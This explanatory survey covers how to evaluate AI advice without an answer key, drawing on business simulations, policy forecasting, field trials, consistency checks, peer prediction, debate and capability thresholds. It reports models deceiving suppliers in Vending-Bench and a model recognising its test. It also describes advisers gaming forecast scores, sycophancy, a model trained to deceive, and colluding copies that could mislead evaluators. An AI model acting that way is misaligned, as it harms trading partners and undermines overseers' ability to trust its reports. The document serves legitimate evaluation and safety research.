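When an AI system competes against people, their scores serve as the human baseline. The board game Diplomacy is a useful test because its seven players negotiate in private and can break their promises. In 2022, researchers at Meta entered an AI system called Cicero in 40 online games against people. Its average score was more than double that of its opponents, and it ranked in the top tenth of players who had taken part in more than one game. The opponents were ordinary league players, and turns were short. Cicero also combined a language model with a planning program built for Diplomacy, so its success is weak evidence of how a general model would negotiate.

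War games seldom have such a clear score. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how 214 national security experts and teams simulated by language models handled the same choices in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly resembled the experts but differed on particular actions. The game did not establish what each choice would have led to, so nobody could say whether the experts or the models had played better. An experiment like this measures agreement with experts, as TASTE does, and would penalize a model that had found a better way out of the crisis. The models were also several generations older than today's.

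### Luck and exploitable rules

A long simulation contains thousands of decisions but produces only one final number, and an early accident can affect everything after it. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in its best run on CEO-Bench and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. Chen and colleagues rank models by their best run, which puts GPT-5.6 Sol second. If the bankrupt runs count as zero, the model's average is $3.8 million and its median is zero. All the runs used the same random seed, a number that fixes many of the simulation's chance events, so another seed might have favoured different models.

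CEO Arena has 24 results for each model, but they come from only three seeds. Vending-Bench 2 averages five runs, and Opus 5 leads Opus 4.7 by $245, but the margin of error on each score is over $1,000. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, a model with 9 billion parameters came first among 11 models. Models that small rarely lead tests of general ability, so its ranking may be partly due to luck or a habit that happens to suit this simulation.

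Models can also profit from faults in a simulation's rules. Chen and colleagues point out that a language model plays the suppliers in Vending-Bench and may reward promises that no real supplier would believe. Their own simulation decides almost everything by formula, which removes that weakness but also makes negotiation less realistic. *Business Arena* (2026) describes this as the central tension in business simulations, because simpler markets are easier to score but leave out much of what makes business hard.

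The final score sometimes rewards deception. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments. The proceeds count as profit in the final balance, though a real company might lose its suppliers or end up in court. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulated year of online trading, gives separate scores for negotiation, avoiding fraud and four other skills, so an evaluator can see more of how a model made its money.

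Some models recognise the test they are taking. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the paper about Vending-Bench. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customer complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and finished 12th. A low score like this is weak evidence that the model would run a real shop badly.

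The human comparisons are uneven as well. TasteVal's experts worked a median of 67 hours on each attempt, while *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* used only two people for its comparison and Vending-Bench 2 used an estimate. Even TasteVal had only about three experts per task, and their results varied widely. It used the best attempt as the baseline, which made the baseline harder to beat, but a larger group would probably have included someone who did better.

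### From the simulation to a real shop

A more basic doubt is that success in a simulation may not carry over to the real world. Anthropic and Andon Labs began to test this by having a Claude model run a small real shop. In a second phase, Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, and the shop did better. But the model also had new instructions and tools, so we can't credit the improvement to the newer models alone. A stronger test would have several models run similar shops and check whether they ranked in the same order as in the simulation.

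Until someone does this, a high balance is better evidence that a model can keep a long plan coherent than that it can outthink real competitors. A low balance is also hard to interpret, because tests that seem alike can rank models differently. Opus 5.5, for example, led TasteVal but earned less than the older Opus 5 on Vending-Bench 2.

Andon Labs has since put AI agents in charge of real cafés, stores and radio stations. In *Vending-Bench*, its co-founder Petersson (2026) proposes turning the records of these businesses into tests that evaluators can repeat. This would make the situations more realistic, but a record shows only how customers responded to the price the agent set, not how they would have responded to a different one.

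## Policy advice, where only one option is ever tried

Advice to governments is hard to evaluate because only one option is ever tried. Suppose a city expects a water shortage next summer, and an AI adviser recommends repairing leaking pipes instead of running a publicity campaign to save water. The advice is right if the repairs do better than the campaign would have done, but the city carries out only the repairs. If it still has to ration water, the campaign might have failed too, and if it avoids rationing, the campaign might have worked just as well for less money. Judging the advice therefore requires some estimate of the counterfactual, which is what would have happened under the other option.

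### Why forecasts of each option don't settle it

An evaluator could ask the adviser how likely each option is to succeed and score the forecasts later. Say the adviser gives the repairs a 50 percent chance of preventing rationing and the campaign 10 percent, so the city chooses the repairs. Over many such decisions, the options the adviser rated at 50 percent succeed about half the time, and its forecasts look accurate. But if the campaign had a 90 percent chance, the adviser steered the city away from a much better option, and nobody will find out because the options it rates poorly never get tried.

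Scoring can even reward a false forecast. Suppose the adviser believes the city has a 50 percent chance of avoiding rationing with the repairs and a 10 percent chance with the campaign. The city always takes the option with the higher forecast, and the evaluator applies the Brier score, where lower is better, to that option alone. An honest adviser expects a score of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the adviser instead reports 5 percent for the repairs, the city runs the campaign, and the adviser expects 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The lie improves the adviser's score but cuts the city's chance of avoiding rationing from 50 percent to 10 percent.

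An AI adviser trained on such scores could learn to talk down options whose results are hard to predict, without intending to deceive anyone.

### Giving every option a chance

The remedy comes from the theory of decision markets, in which people forecast the result of each option before somebody chooses one. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, showed that honest forecasting pays if every option keeps some chance of being chosen and the evaluator divides each score by that chance. The city might take the option with the higher forecast 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent of the time. The adviser's expected Brier scores are then as follows:

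| Method | Honest report (50%, 10%) | False report (5%, 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| City always takes the higher forecast | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| City randomises, scores unweighted | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| City randomises, scores divided by the chance | 0.34 | 0.54 |

Randomising alone is not enough, since the false report still scores higher in the second row. In the third row, the city chooses an option with probability d and the evaluator divides that option's score by d, so d cancels out of the adviser's expected score. That expected score is then the sum of the scores the adviser would get if the city could try both options, so the adviser can no longer gain by steering the choice.

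Chen, Kash and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If the assistant favours certain questions, students neglect the rest. But if any question might be marked, and the less likely ones count for more when they are, students should prepare for all of them.

A city that uses a decision market must still randomise its choice. If the city would never choose the campaign, two advisers who disagreed only about the campaign would expect the same score from any given report, so no scoring method could give both of them a reason to tell the truth.

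The drawback is that the city sometimes chooses the option it expects to be worse. Under the 90–10 rule, its chance of avoiding rationing falls from 50 to 46 percent. A 99–1 rule lowers that chance by only 0.4 percentage points, but it makes the scores very noisy because any score for the campaign is multiplied by 100. If the city happened to pick the campaign and it worked, an adviser who had honestly given it a 10 percent chance would get a score of 81, when most scores are about 0.25. That would happen in one decision in a thousand, yet it accounts for 90 percent of the campaign's contribution to the expected score. An evaluator with fifty decisions would probably never see it. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, found that in markets that pay for forecasts, randomising less also raises the maximum the decision-maker might have to pay.

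Officials deciding whether to evacuate a town below a failing dam can't leave people there one time in a hundred to test an adviser's recommendations. A shop can run that kind of test by sending a tenth of its customers the offer it expects to do worse. Evacuation decisions are also too rare for the noise in their outcomes to average out.

The city could instead ask only for a recommendation and reward the adviser if the chosen option succeeds. Recommending the repairs would bring a 50 percent chance of a reward, compared with 10 percent for the campaign, so the adviser has an incentive to be honest even if the city doesn't randomise its choice. But the rewards are a poor measure of skill, because a mediocre adviser in a rainy city would collect more than an excellent one in a desert. The evaluator also still learns nothing about the option the city turned down.

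All of these methods assume that the adviser cares only about its score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes scoring rules that keep forecasts truthful even when advisers also want a particular option to win. In effect, the decision-maker compensates the adviser when its preferred option isn't chosen. This would be hard to set up for an AI system whose preferences nobody knows.

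### Field trials of AI advice

An evaluator can also randomise who receives advice, as in an A/B test. The average outcome in the group without AI advice gives a baseline, so the evaluator doesn't have to work out what each decision would have led to.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial of this kind, with 640 small business owners in Kenya. Some could ask a GPT-4 adviser for help over WhatsApp as often as they liked. The others received business guides as a placebo, which earlier research suggested would have almost no effect. Over the next two months, the researchers surveyed all the owners about revenue and profit. On average, the AI adviser had no detectable effect (an estimated 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.06 to 0.16).

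That average combined different effects on weaker and stronger businesses. According to the final journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the AI lowered performance by nearly 10 percent for owners whose businesses had been doing poorly before the trial, and may have raised it by over 15 percent for those whose businesses had been doing well. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. The weaker owners tended to pick generic suggestions, such as cutting prices and buying advertising. The stronger ones found specific changes that suited their businesses, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash.

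A panel of experts reading the conversations might therefore have rated both groups' advice equally. This explanation is tentative, since it comes from an exploratory analysis of messages and survey answers, and GPT-4 is several generations old. Still, a list of suggestions can help one reader and hurt another who is worse at choosing among them.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran a newer and larger trial in 16 Kenyan clinics in 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without an AI system that commented on their notes during visits. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the AI, but the interval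 ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The effect did not seem to depend on the patient's age or sex or the time of the visit. These comparisons don't show whether the better clinicians gained more, as the better business owners had.

Experts also reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. The odds that they judged a treatment plan appropriate were 71 percent higher with the AI. Judged by these ratings alone, the system was a clear success, but the patients' outcomes did not show whether it helped. Both results could be right, because many patients recover regardless of their treatment plan, and failures were so rare that even a trial with more than 9,000 patients could miss a modest benefit.

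Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. In 1,000 cases where the system had raised a serious alert, reviewers judged its advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 percent, but clinicians followed it fully in only about 20 percent. But *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a review of 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024, found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them, and 67 of these ended up in the clinician's final notes.

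Some trials assess plans without measuring the results of carrying them out. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), 36 students who had practised with an AI tool scored 67.6 percent on their business plans, compared with 60.5 percent for 16 students who had not. The difference was barely significant, and the clinic results are a reason not to assume that better marks for a plan mean a better business.

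Field trials need many people facing similar decisions, so they involve shops and clinics. An evaluator can't find fifty governments in the same crisis and give half of them an AI adviser.

### Policies that researchers have already tested

Researchers have tried some policies on one group of people and not on another, which provides a comparison even though the adviser had no part in it. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models economists' registered study plans, nearly all for randomised experiments, and asked how large the effects would be. The models had no search tools, and the results came out after the models' reported training cutoffs.

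GPT-6 Astra made 862 such forecasts, covering 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect from the other papers. Both errors are small partly because most of the effects were small. Its average squared error, which gives more weight to large misses, was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for guessing the average and 0.040 for always guessing that the policy did nothing. The models' forecast ranges were also about as reliable as stated.

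These forecasts predict a policy's effect, which is what a decision-maker most needs to know. The study had no human forecasts of the same effects, so it does not show whether the models would beat an experienced economist. A few papers accounted for much of the squared error, and an adviser who is usually close but occasionally far off could still do serious damage. Economists also mostly test what they can assign at random, such as cash grants or training courses, and they can't assign a treaty at random.

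Historical cases cover more kinds of policy, but their outcomes may be in the model's training data. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on 40 past policies with published studies of their effects, and deliberately used studies prominent enough to be in the training data. The test therefore shows whether a model can recall and apply evidence, but not whether it would have given good advice at the time.

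When asked whether a policy had increased something, decreased it or made no significant difference, GPT-5.2 was right 94 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 52 percent. On yes-or-no questions the models together scored 98.7 percent, which means little because the right answer to 13 of the 14 questions was "no". One of the hardest cases involved daycare centres that began fining parents for collecting their children late. Lateness increased, apparently because parents came to see the fine as a price, but only 39 percent of the models' answers were correct.

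He concludes that models struggle when a finding contradicts intuition. The evidence for this is mixed. On the three-way questions, accuracy was 69 percent for counter-intuitive findings and 68 percent for obvious ones, although asking for step-by-step reasoning helped more with the obvious ones. A more worrying result for anyone who wants advice is that accuracy on these questions fell from 72 to 34 percent when the prompt included an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect. An official who already leans toward one option could easily get such a model to agree.

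Experts who grade advice about a real historical decision usually know how it turned out, so they may mark down a sensible gamble that failed. To limit this, an evaluator can disguise the case and give graders only the information available at the time. But a decision about whether to go to war still has no comparison group, so graders have to rely on their own opinion of what the other choice would have led to.

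### Rating policy memos

For most policy advice, evaluators have only expert opinion to rely on. Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, took ten papers from a leading Chinese journal on social security and removed the policy recommendations. GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote new ones from the rest of each paper. Three experts then ranked the models' recommendations and the originals without knowing who had written them. DeepSeek-R1's recommendations came first on nine papers and GPT-4o's came last on nine, with the originals usually in between.

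The blinding may have put the human authors at a disadvantage. They had written paragraphs while the models wrote bullet points, so Ke and colleagues condensed the human text into bullet points too. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models being compared, drafted the condensed versions. Other experts checked that the meaning was preserved, but a list can include every proposal and still leave out the arguments for them.

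DeepSeek-R1's proposals were also much more specific. Its proposal for delivery riders on low incomes would calculate pension contributions on 40 to 50 percent of the standard base and fine companies that evaded the rules two to three times the unpaid amount. The human authors had called only for flexible payments that matched riders' incomes. The model's version is easier to act on, but nobody tested whether 40 percent was the right figure or whether riders would join the scheme. It also called the cost controllable without estimating it. Ke and colleagues conclude that the models were weak on financial risk and on balancing competing interests.

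AI graders' bias toward their own output also appears when they score policy advice. In *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026), two of the three AI graders gave higher scores to recommendations they wrote themselves.

### Facts and values

Two experts may rank the same memos differently because one has noticed an error, or because they want different things. An evaluator can check many of the facts against an answer key. RAND's *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* describes one such benchmark, in which a model must compare claims with the research reports they supposedly come from. A model that misreports its sources will give bad advice regardless of what the reader values.

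Checking the facts does not settle what to do. Suppose the repairs would raise every household's water bill, while the campaign would cost almost nothing but leave a greater risk of rationing. Two councillors could accept the same forecasts and vote differently because one worries more about poor families' bills, and no later event would show that either was mistaken.

*Street-Level AI* (2025) had language models rank homeless people by who should get help first. The rankings had almost no correlation with official scoring systems, and sometimes a negative one, and they predicted who actually received services less well than those systems did. The models may have lacked knowledge that caseworkers have, or they may have weighed factors such as children and illness differently. A low correlation doesn't show which explanation is right. The study treats such trade-offs as a matter for communities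 and political processes, so by its standard a model would be at fault for departing from their priorities even if its own were defensible.

An evaluator can separate the quality of policy advice from the priorities behind it by writing the priorities into the task. If the prompt says that a council will accept a one-in-five risk of rationing to keep bills down, experts with different politics can still judge whether the recommendation follows from that. This works only for priorities that can be stated in advance, and councils often discover theirs while arguing about a proposal.

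### Sound advice and persuasive advice

Advice is sound if the option it recommends is better than the alternatives, given what the adviser could have known, and persuasive if people follow it. A panel that ranks memos sees only the text, so it may reward confident wording, exact figures and a neat timetable, which a model can supply as easily for a bad plan as for a good one.

People can also like advice without following it. Participants in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of any winnings to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither kind changed how much they gave. There is no correct amount to give, so the experiment could not test whether the advice was sound. It does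 show that a high approval rating is weak evidence even that the advice influenced people's decisions.

Experiments that are still under way offer a more direct test. Models could write memos recommending one of the two programmes being compared, and officials could rate the memos before anyone knew the results. If the highest-rated memos backed the better programme no more often than the others did, the ratings would be measuring persuasiveness.

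## Checks that need no answer at all

Evaluators can catch some errors without consulting an expert or waiting for the outcome, because a model's answers sometimes contradict one another. Suppose a model gives a 30 percent chance that a city will ration water next summer, and a 40 percent chance that it will ration water and its mayor will lose the next election. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it also requires the city to ration water. At least one of the forecasts is wrong, but the contradiction alone doesn't show which.

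### From a contradiction to a sure loss

One way to measure the size of such a mistake is to calculate how much money the model would lose by betting at its own probabilities. Each probability is treated as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. A trader buys a ticket on rationing from the model for $0.30 and sells it a ticket on the combination for $0.40, which leaves the trader with $0.10.

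| What happens | Trader collects | Trader pays | Trader's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rationing | $0 | $0 | $0.10 |
| Rationing, mayor wins | $1 | $0 | $1.10 |
| Rationing, mayor loses | $1 | $1 | $0.10 |

The model loses at least ten cents in every case.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used this idea to score ten kinds of consistency check on one scale. Their measure is the largest profit a trader could guarantee against the forecaster under a standard rule for pricing bets. If a forecaster gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the guaranteed profit is

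−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This measure is zero when p and q add up to 1. Probabilities of 50 and 60 percent give about 0.01, the threshold at which Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed. Probabilities of 89 and 1 percent also miss 100 percent by ten points, but they give about 0.06, because the same gap is a bigger mistake when one of the events is judged nearly impossible.

### Contradictions in strong models

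These checks are most useful when nobody is good enough to mark the answers. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tried them on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. They gave Leela 200,000 positions with no pawns and no castling rights, each in several orientations. Rotating the board in such a position doesn't change who should win, but in 0.6 percent of them Leela's evaluation shifted by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). A deliberate search for troublesome positions found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling.

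The chess engine Leela fails some of these checks but would still beat any grandmaster, so a failed check proves an error but not a lack of skill. Evaluators need to know how often a model contradicts itself, and how badly.

GPT-4 often gave inconsistent answers. Fluri and colleagues counted a strong violation when the inconsistency exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 had strong violations on 11 percent of questions paired with their opposites and on 59 percent of checks that involved conditional probabilities. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to make bail decisions. In 78 of 1,560 cases, it refused bail to a suspect but granted it when they made the suspect's criminal record worse.

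ACCoRD, which Cooper and colleagues include in their Conceptual Reasoning Index, applies such checks to philosophy and similar subjects. It collects probabilities or rankings of options from separate copies of a model, then tests whether the replies are consistent. A model fails, for instance, if it ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A. AI models wrote close to 14,000 constraints of 18 types. The team checked and approved 567 by hand, and only those count toward the index. The hand-checking matters because a badly worded pair of questions can make a consistent model look inconsistent. If one question is whether a bill will pass by June and the other is whether parliament will vote it down by June, the two probabilities need not add up to 100 percent, since parliament may not vote by then. In August 2026 the best models still scored well below perfect.

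### Does consistency track accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight language models, using questions with known outcomes. The more consistent forecasters tended to have better (lower) Brier scores. With all ten checks combined, the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the question set and the inconsistency measure. Part of this correlation arises because better models are better at both. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.38 and 0.55, so consistency seems to have been a somewhat better indicator of forecasting skill than an ordinary benchmark. The number of forecasters was small, and most of the models are now more than two years old.

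The best check was the conditional one, which tested whether the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, equals the probability of both. Its correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.92, compared with −0.36 to 0.67 for the check on opposites. One likely reason for the gap is that a forecaster who answers 50 percent to everything passes the check on opposites but fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

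Removing contradictions between forecasts does not necessarily make them more accurate. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of reconciling a GPT-5.1 forecaster's answers to related questions. The forecaster could search the news. Using a language model with no special training to reconcile the answers removed every contradiction they measured but made the Brier score 4 percent worse. Moving the probabilities to a nearby consistent set also removed every contradiction, and improved the score by 2.8 percent. The most accurate method used a small model trained to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts before revising each one. It improved the score by 9.3 percent, though it left some contradictions in place. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7 percent, so most of the gain seems to have come from evidence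 in the reasoning rather than from consistency.

Beliefs can also be perfectly consistent and false throughout. A physicist in 1880 who was 99 percent sure that the luminiferous aether existed, put the chance that it didn't at 1 percent, and worked out everything else from there would have passed every check in this section so far. Failing a consistency check is evidence of a bad forecaster, but passing them all doesn't prove that a forecaster is good. The checks also become less useful once developers train against them. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations on opposites fell from 11 to 3 percent, but those on paraphrased questions rose from 12.5 to 17 percent.

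Their great advantage is speed. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, and an evaluator can run them today.

### Peer prediction

Evaluators can also compare answers from different respondents. In peer prediction, a respondent earns a reward for an answer that helps predict what others report. If two reviewers read a research plan carefully, each review helps predict the other because both depend on the plan. A review by someone who hasn't read the plan is much less useful for this.

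Simply paying reviewers to agree would be a mistake. A reviewer who spotted a flaw that most people miss would earn more by keeping quiet. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, avoided this by rewarding answers that are more common than people expected. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. A respondent who chose answer k then scores

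ln(x_k / y_k) + Σ_j x_j ln(p_j / x_j)

Here x is the actual share giving an answer, y is the group's average prediction of that share (a geometric mean), and p is the respondent's own prediction. The first term rewards an answer that is more common than the group predicted. The sum is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

Suppose ten reviewers say whether a plan has a fatal flaw. Four say yes, and each predicts that 30 percent of the group will say yes. The other six say no, and each predicts that 15 percent of the group will say yes.

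| Answer | Actual share | Average prediction | Score for answer | Score for prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 19.8% | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.68 |
| No | 60% | 78.6% | −0.27 | −0.18 | −0.45 |

The minority scores higher, because "yes" was about twice as common as the group had predicted.

Nobody knows the shares in advance, so reviewers have to go by the score they expect. Reviewers who see a flaw take that as a sign that others will see it too, so they predict that 30 percent will say "yes". They know that anyone who missed it will predict less, so they expect the group to underestimate "yes". Reviewers who see no flaw expect 85 percent to say "no", and they know that those who see one will predict only 70 percent, so they expect the group to underestimate "no". Each reviewer therefore expects the highest score from answering honestly, provided the others do too. Prelec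 showed that this holds even for people who believe they are in the minority.

The proof assumes that respondents start from the same background beliefs and differ only in what each has noticed. It also needs many respondents, as *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out, because the score compares predictions with actual shares, and in a group of ten, one person's answer changes a share by ten percentage points.

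### Language models as the peers

An evaluator can easily get a large group of answers from a language model by asking it the same question many times. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used Prelec's score to train a model to be less sycophantic, or less prone to telling users what they want to hear. For each true-or-false question, they sampled a group of answers from the model while a user pressed a view on it, and rewarded each answer by its score within the group. The training did not use an answer key. Afterward, the model changed its answer under pressure 4 percent of the time, down from 23 percent, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80 to 93 percent.

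This worked because the model often knew the answer and was deferring to the user. Mytsyk and colleagues note that their setup describes the model's belief, not the correct answer. If the model believed something false, its honest answers would repeat it.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, compared answers from several models with the help of a separate and possibly much weaker one. The weaker model estimates how probable one model's answer is, then estimates it again after reading another model's answer to the same question. The answer it read earns

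ln P(other answer | this answer) − ln P(other answer)

If reading one answer raises the probability of the other from 10 to 40 percent, the first answer earns a score of ln 4, or about 1.39. The weaker model does not have to judge which answer is right.

Qiu and colleagues used about 37,000 questions with known answers, but consulted the answer key only to check the results. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, which lowered its accuracy. Training it on peer prediction scores then recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the model computing the scores had only 135 million parameters. Ordinary AI graders did worse than random guessing at telling honest answers from deceptive ones when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times larger than the model computing the scores.

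In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) report a similar advantage from asking an AI overseer how much information answers share instead of how good they are. When they manipulated the answers to fool the overseer, their method still ranked an honest answer above a problematic one 70 to 77 percent of the time, while some other methods fell toward chance.

### Peers that share their mistakes

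All these scores depend on respondents having separate evidence, but language models learn from much of the same text. If two models picked up the same false belief from the same web pages, one model's answer helps predict the other's, and Qiu and colleagues' formula gives both models higher scores.

Adding more models may help very little. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) judges a crowd's diversity by how weakly its members' errors correlate, not by how widely their estimates spread. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 12 models reduces error about as much as averaging 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand models would do no better than two independent ones. Evaluators can measure this correlation on questions with known answers, but it may differ on the questions they care about.

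Respondents might also coordinate, most simply by all saying "yes" and predicting that everybody will. Each answer then earns ln(1/1), or zero, under Prelec's score. Answers in the example with ten reviewers earned 0.12 on average, so coordinating this way does no better on this part of the score. Mytsyk and colleagues proved more generally that a large group agreeing in advance on a rule for answering cannot earn more for its answers than it would by being honest.

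Reviewers who lie together can still earn the same scores as honest ones, because if all ten swapped "yes" and "no" in both their answers and their predictions, every score would be unchanged. An evaluator would need outside evidence to notice. Qiu and colleagues' proofs cover a model that deceives on its own but do not rule out collusion, which they call a challenging problem for further research. This is a serious gap for safety work, where an evaluator may be comparing several copies of one model that could all have the same reason to mislead.

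### Debate and critique

Evaluators can also have AI models help a person find faults in answers. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the best-known version, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. A judge who could not have found the flaw in an argument alone may still recognise it once an opponent points it out. In critique, a simpler form, a model lists possible faults in a piece of work and the judge decides which are real.

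Experimenters test whether this helps by using questions with known answers and hiding the answers from the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two models read a long passage and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judges could not see the passage, except for quotations that software had verified. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a debate. Weaker language models acting as judges were right 76 percent of the time with a debate and 48 percent without one.

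The hidden passage may explain much of that success. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with language models as judges. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone.

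A government choosing between two water policies usually has no answer key. No hidden passage contains the answer, and a genuine quotation won't settle whether residents will accept higher bills. The judge of a debate may follow every argument and still weigh them badly, as physicists in 1880 would have done in a debate about the aether. Both debaters might share a false assumption, and then neither would attack it. Without a key, an experimenter can't tell a persuasive falsehood from a good argument, and so can't discover that judges keep falling for a certain trick and change the rules to prevent it. Tests with hidden answers can show that a debate format is bad, but a good result is only moderate evidence that the format will work on questions without a key.

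### A benchmark built from criticism

Marro and colleagues apply the same idea to benchmarks, for a time when people can neither write questions hard enough for the best models nor check the answers. In their method, an answer counts as correct if no critic can show a specific error in it. They tried this in mathematics with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2:

1. A model writes a question and answers it. The other models look for errors in the answer and ambiguities in the question, and one successful objection removes the question.
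2. Each of the other models answers the question.
3. The question's author either accepts an answer or identifies a specific error, or a gap that makes the answer impossible to check.
4. The two models debate the objection for up to five turns each. Models that took no part then vote, and if they are not unanimous, a person with an advanced degree in mathematics or computer science decides.

People therefore judge only narrow claims, such as whether a counterexample really contradicts a particular step. To turn the results into scores, Marro and colleagues extend the Bradley–Terry model:

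P(answer survives) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β − α − δ))

Here β is the strength of the model answering, α is the strength of the question's author, and δ is how much harder the question is than the author's other questions. If β exceeds α + δ by 1, the answer has a 73 percent chance of surviving. Nobody has to label a question as hard, because its difficulty is estimated from how often models fail on it.

The models produced 1,897 usable attempts at one another's questions, and about 65 percent of the answers survived. People had to settle only 44 disputes over answers. The ranking of models correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with their scores on three mathematics competitions. That is encouraging, but it is not a severe test, since almost any sensible method would rank GPT-5.2 above GPT-3.5.

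Marro and colleagues also replaced the human judges with each of the models. The rankings barely changed, but people had so few disputes left to decide that the rankings could hardly have changed much. Another result is better evidence that weak models can judge critiques. A stronger model found that GPT-3.5 answered only 16 percent of the questions correctly, but it agreed with 95 percent of GPT-3.5's verdicts on critiques.

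To look for errors the critics had missed, the team compared surviving answers to the same question. In 4.2 percent of 3,779 pairs, the answers contradicted each other, so at least one was wrong. For any two of the four strongest models, the figure was at most 0.4 percent. Like other consistency checks, this one misses mistakes that both models make. The method also excludes problems that are too hard for every model, because the author's own answer has to survive first.

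This method works best where a wrong answer contains a fault that someone can point to and check. Marro and colleagues caution against using it elsewhere, and they leave open whether it could work for policy analysis. It would suit parts of a policy memo. If a memo recommends a desalination plant to prevent a shortage next summer, a critic can point out that one takes six years to build, and a council can verify that in an afternoon. But a research proposal can be sound in every detail and still ask a question that isn't worth four months of work, in which case a critic has no faulty line to quote.

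## Deciding whether a model is dangerous from evidence of this kind

Developers use capability thresholds to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. A developer can release a model with its existing safeguards unless the model's measured capability is above the threshold, in which case the developer has to strengthen them.

For AI research, Anthropic asked in early 2026 whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, if staff made modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work through a long task). The three months matter because people usually keep finding better ways to use a new model.

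### Why a typical score is not enough

A model that completes 60 percent of the research tasks in a test can do at least that well. With clearer instructions, more time or better tools, it might complete 80 percent. To claim that the model cannot do a researcher's job, a developer needs an upper bound, a level of ability that the model would not exceed even if skilled people tried hard to get the most out of it.

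A test can put an upper bound on a model's ability only if the model fails it and more effort would not have changed the result. When a model passes nearly everything, evaluators call the test saturated, and the score no longer provides an upper bound. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not use the results to put an upper bound on its ability. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

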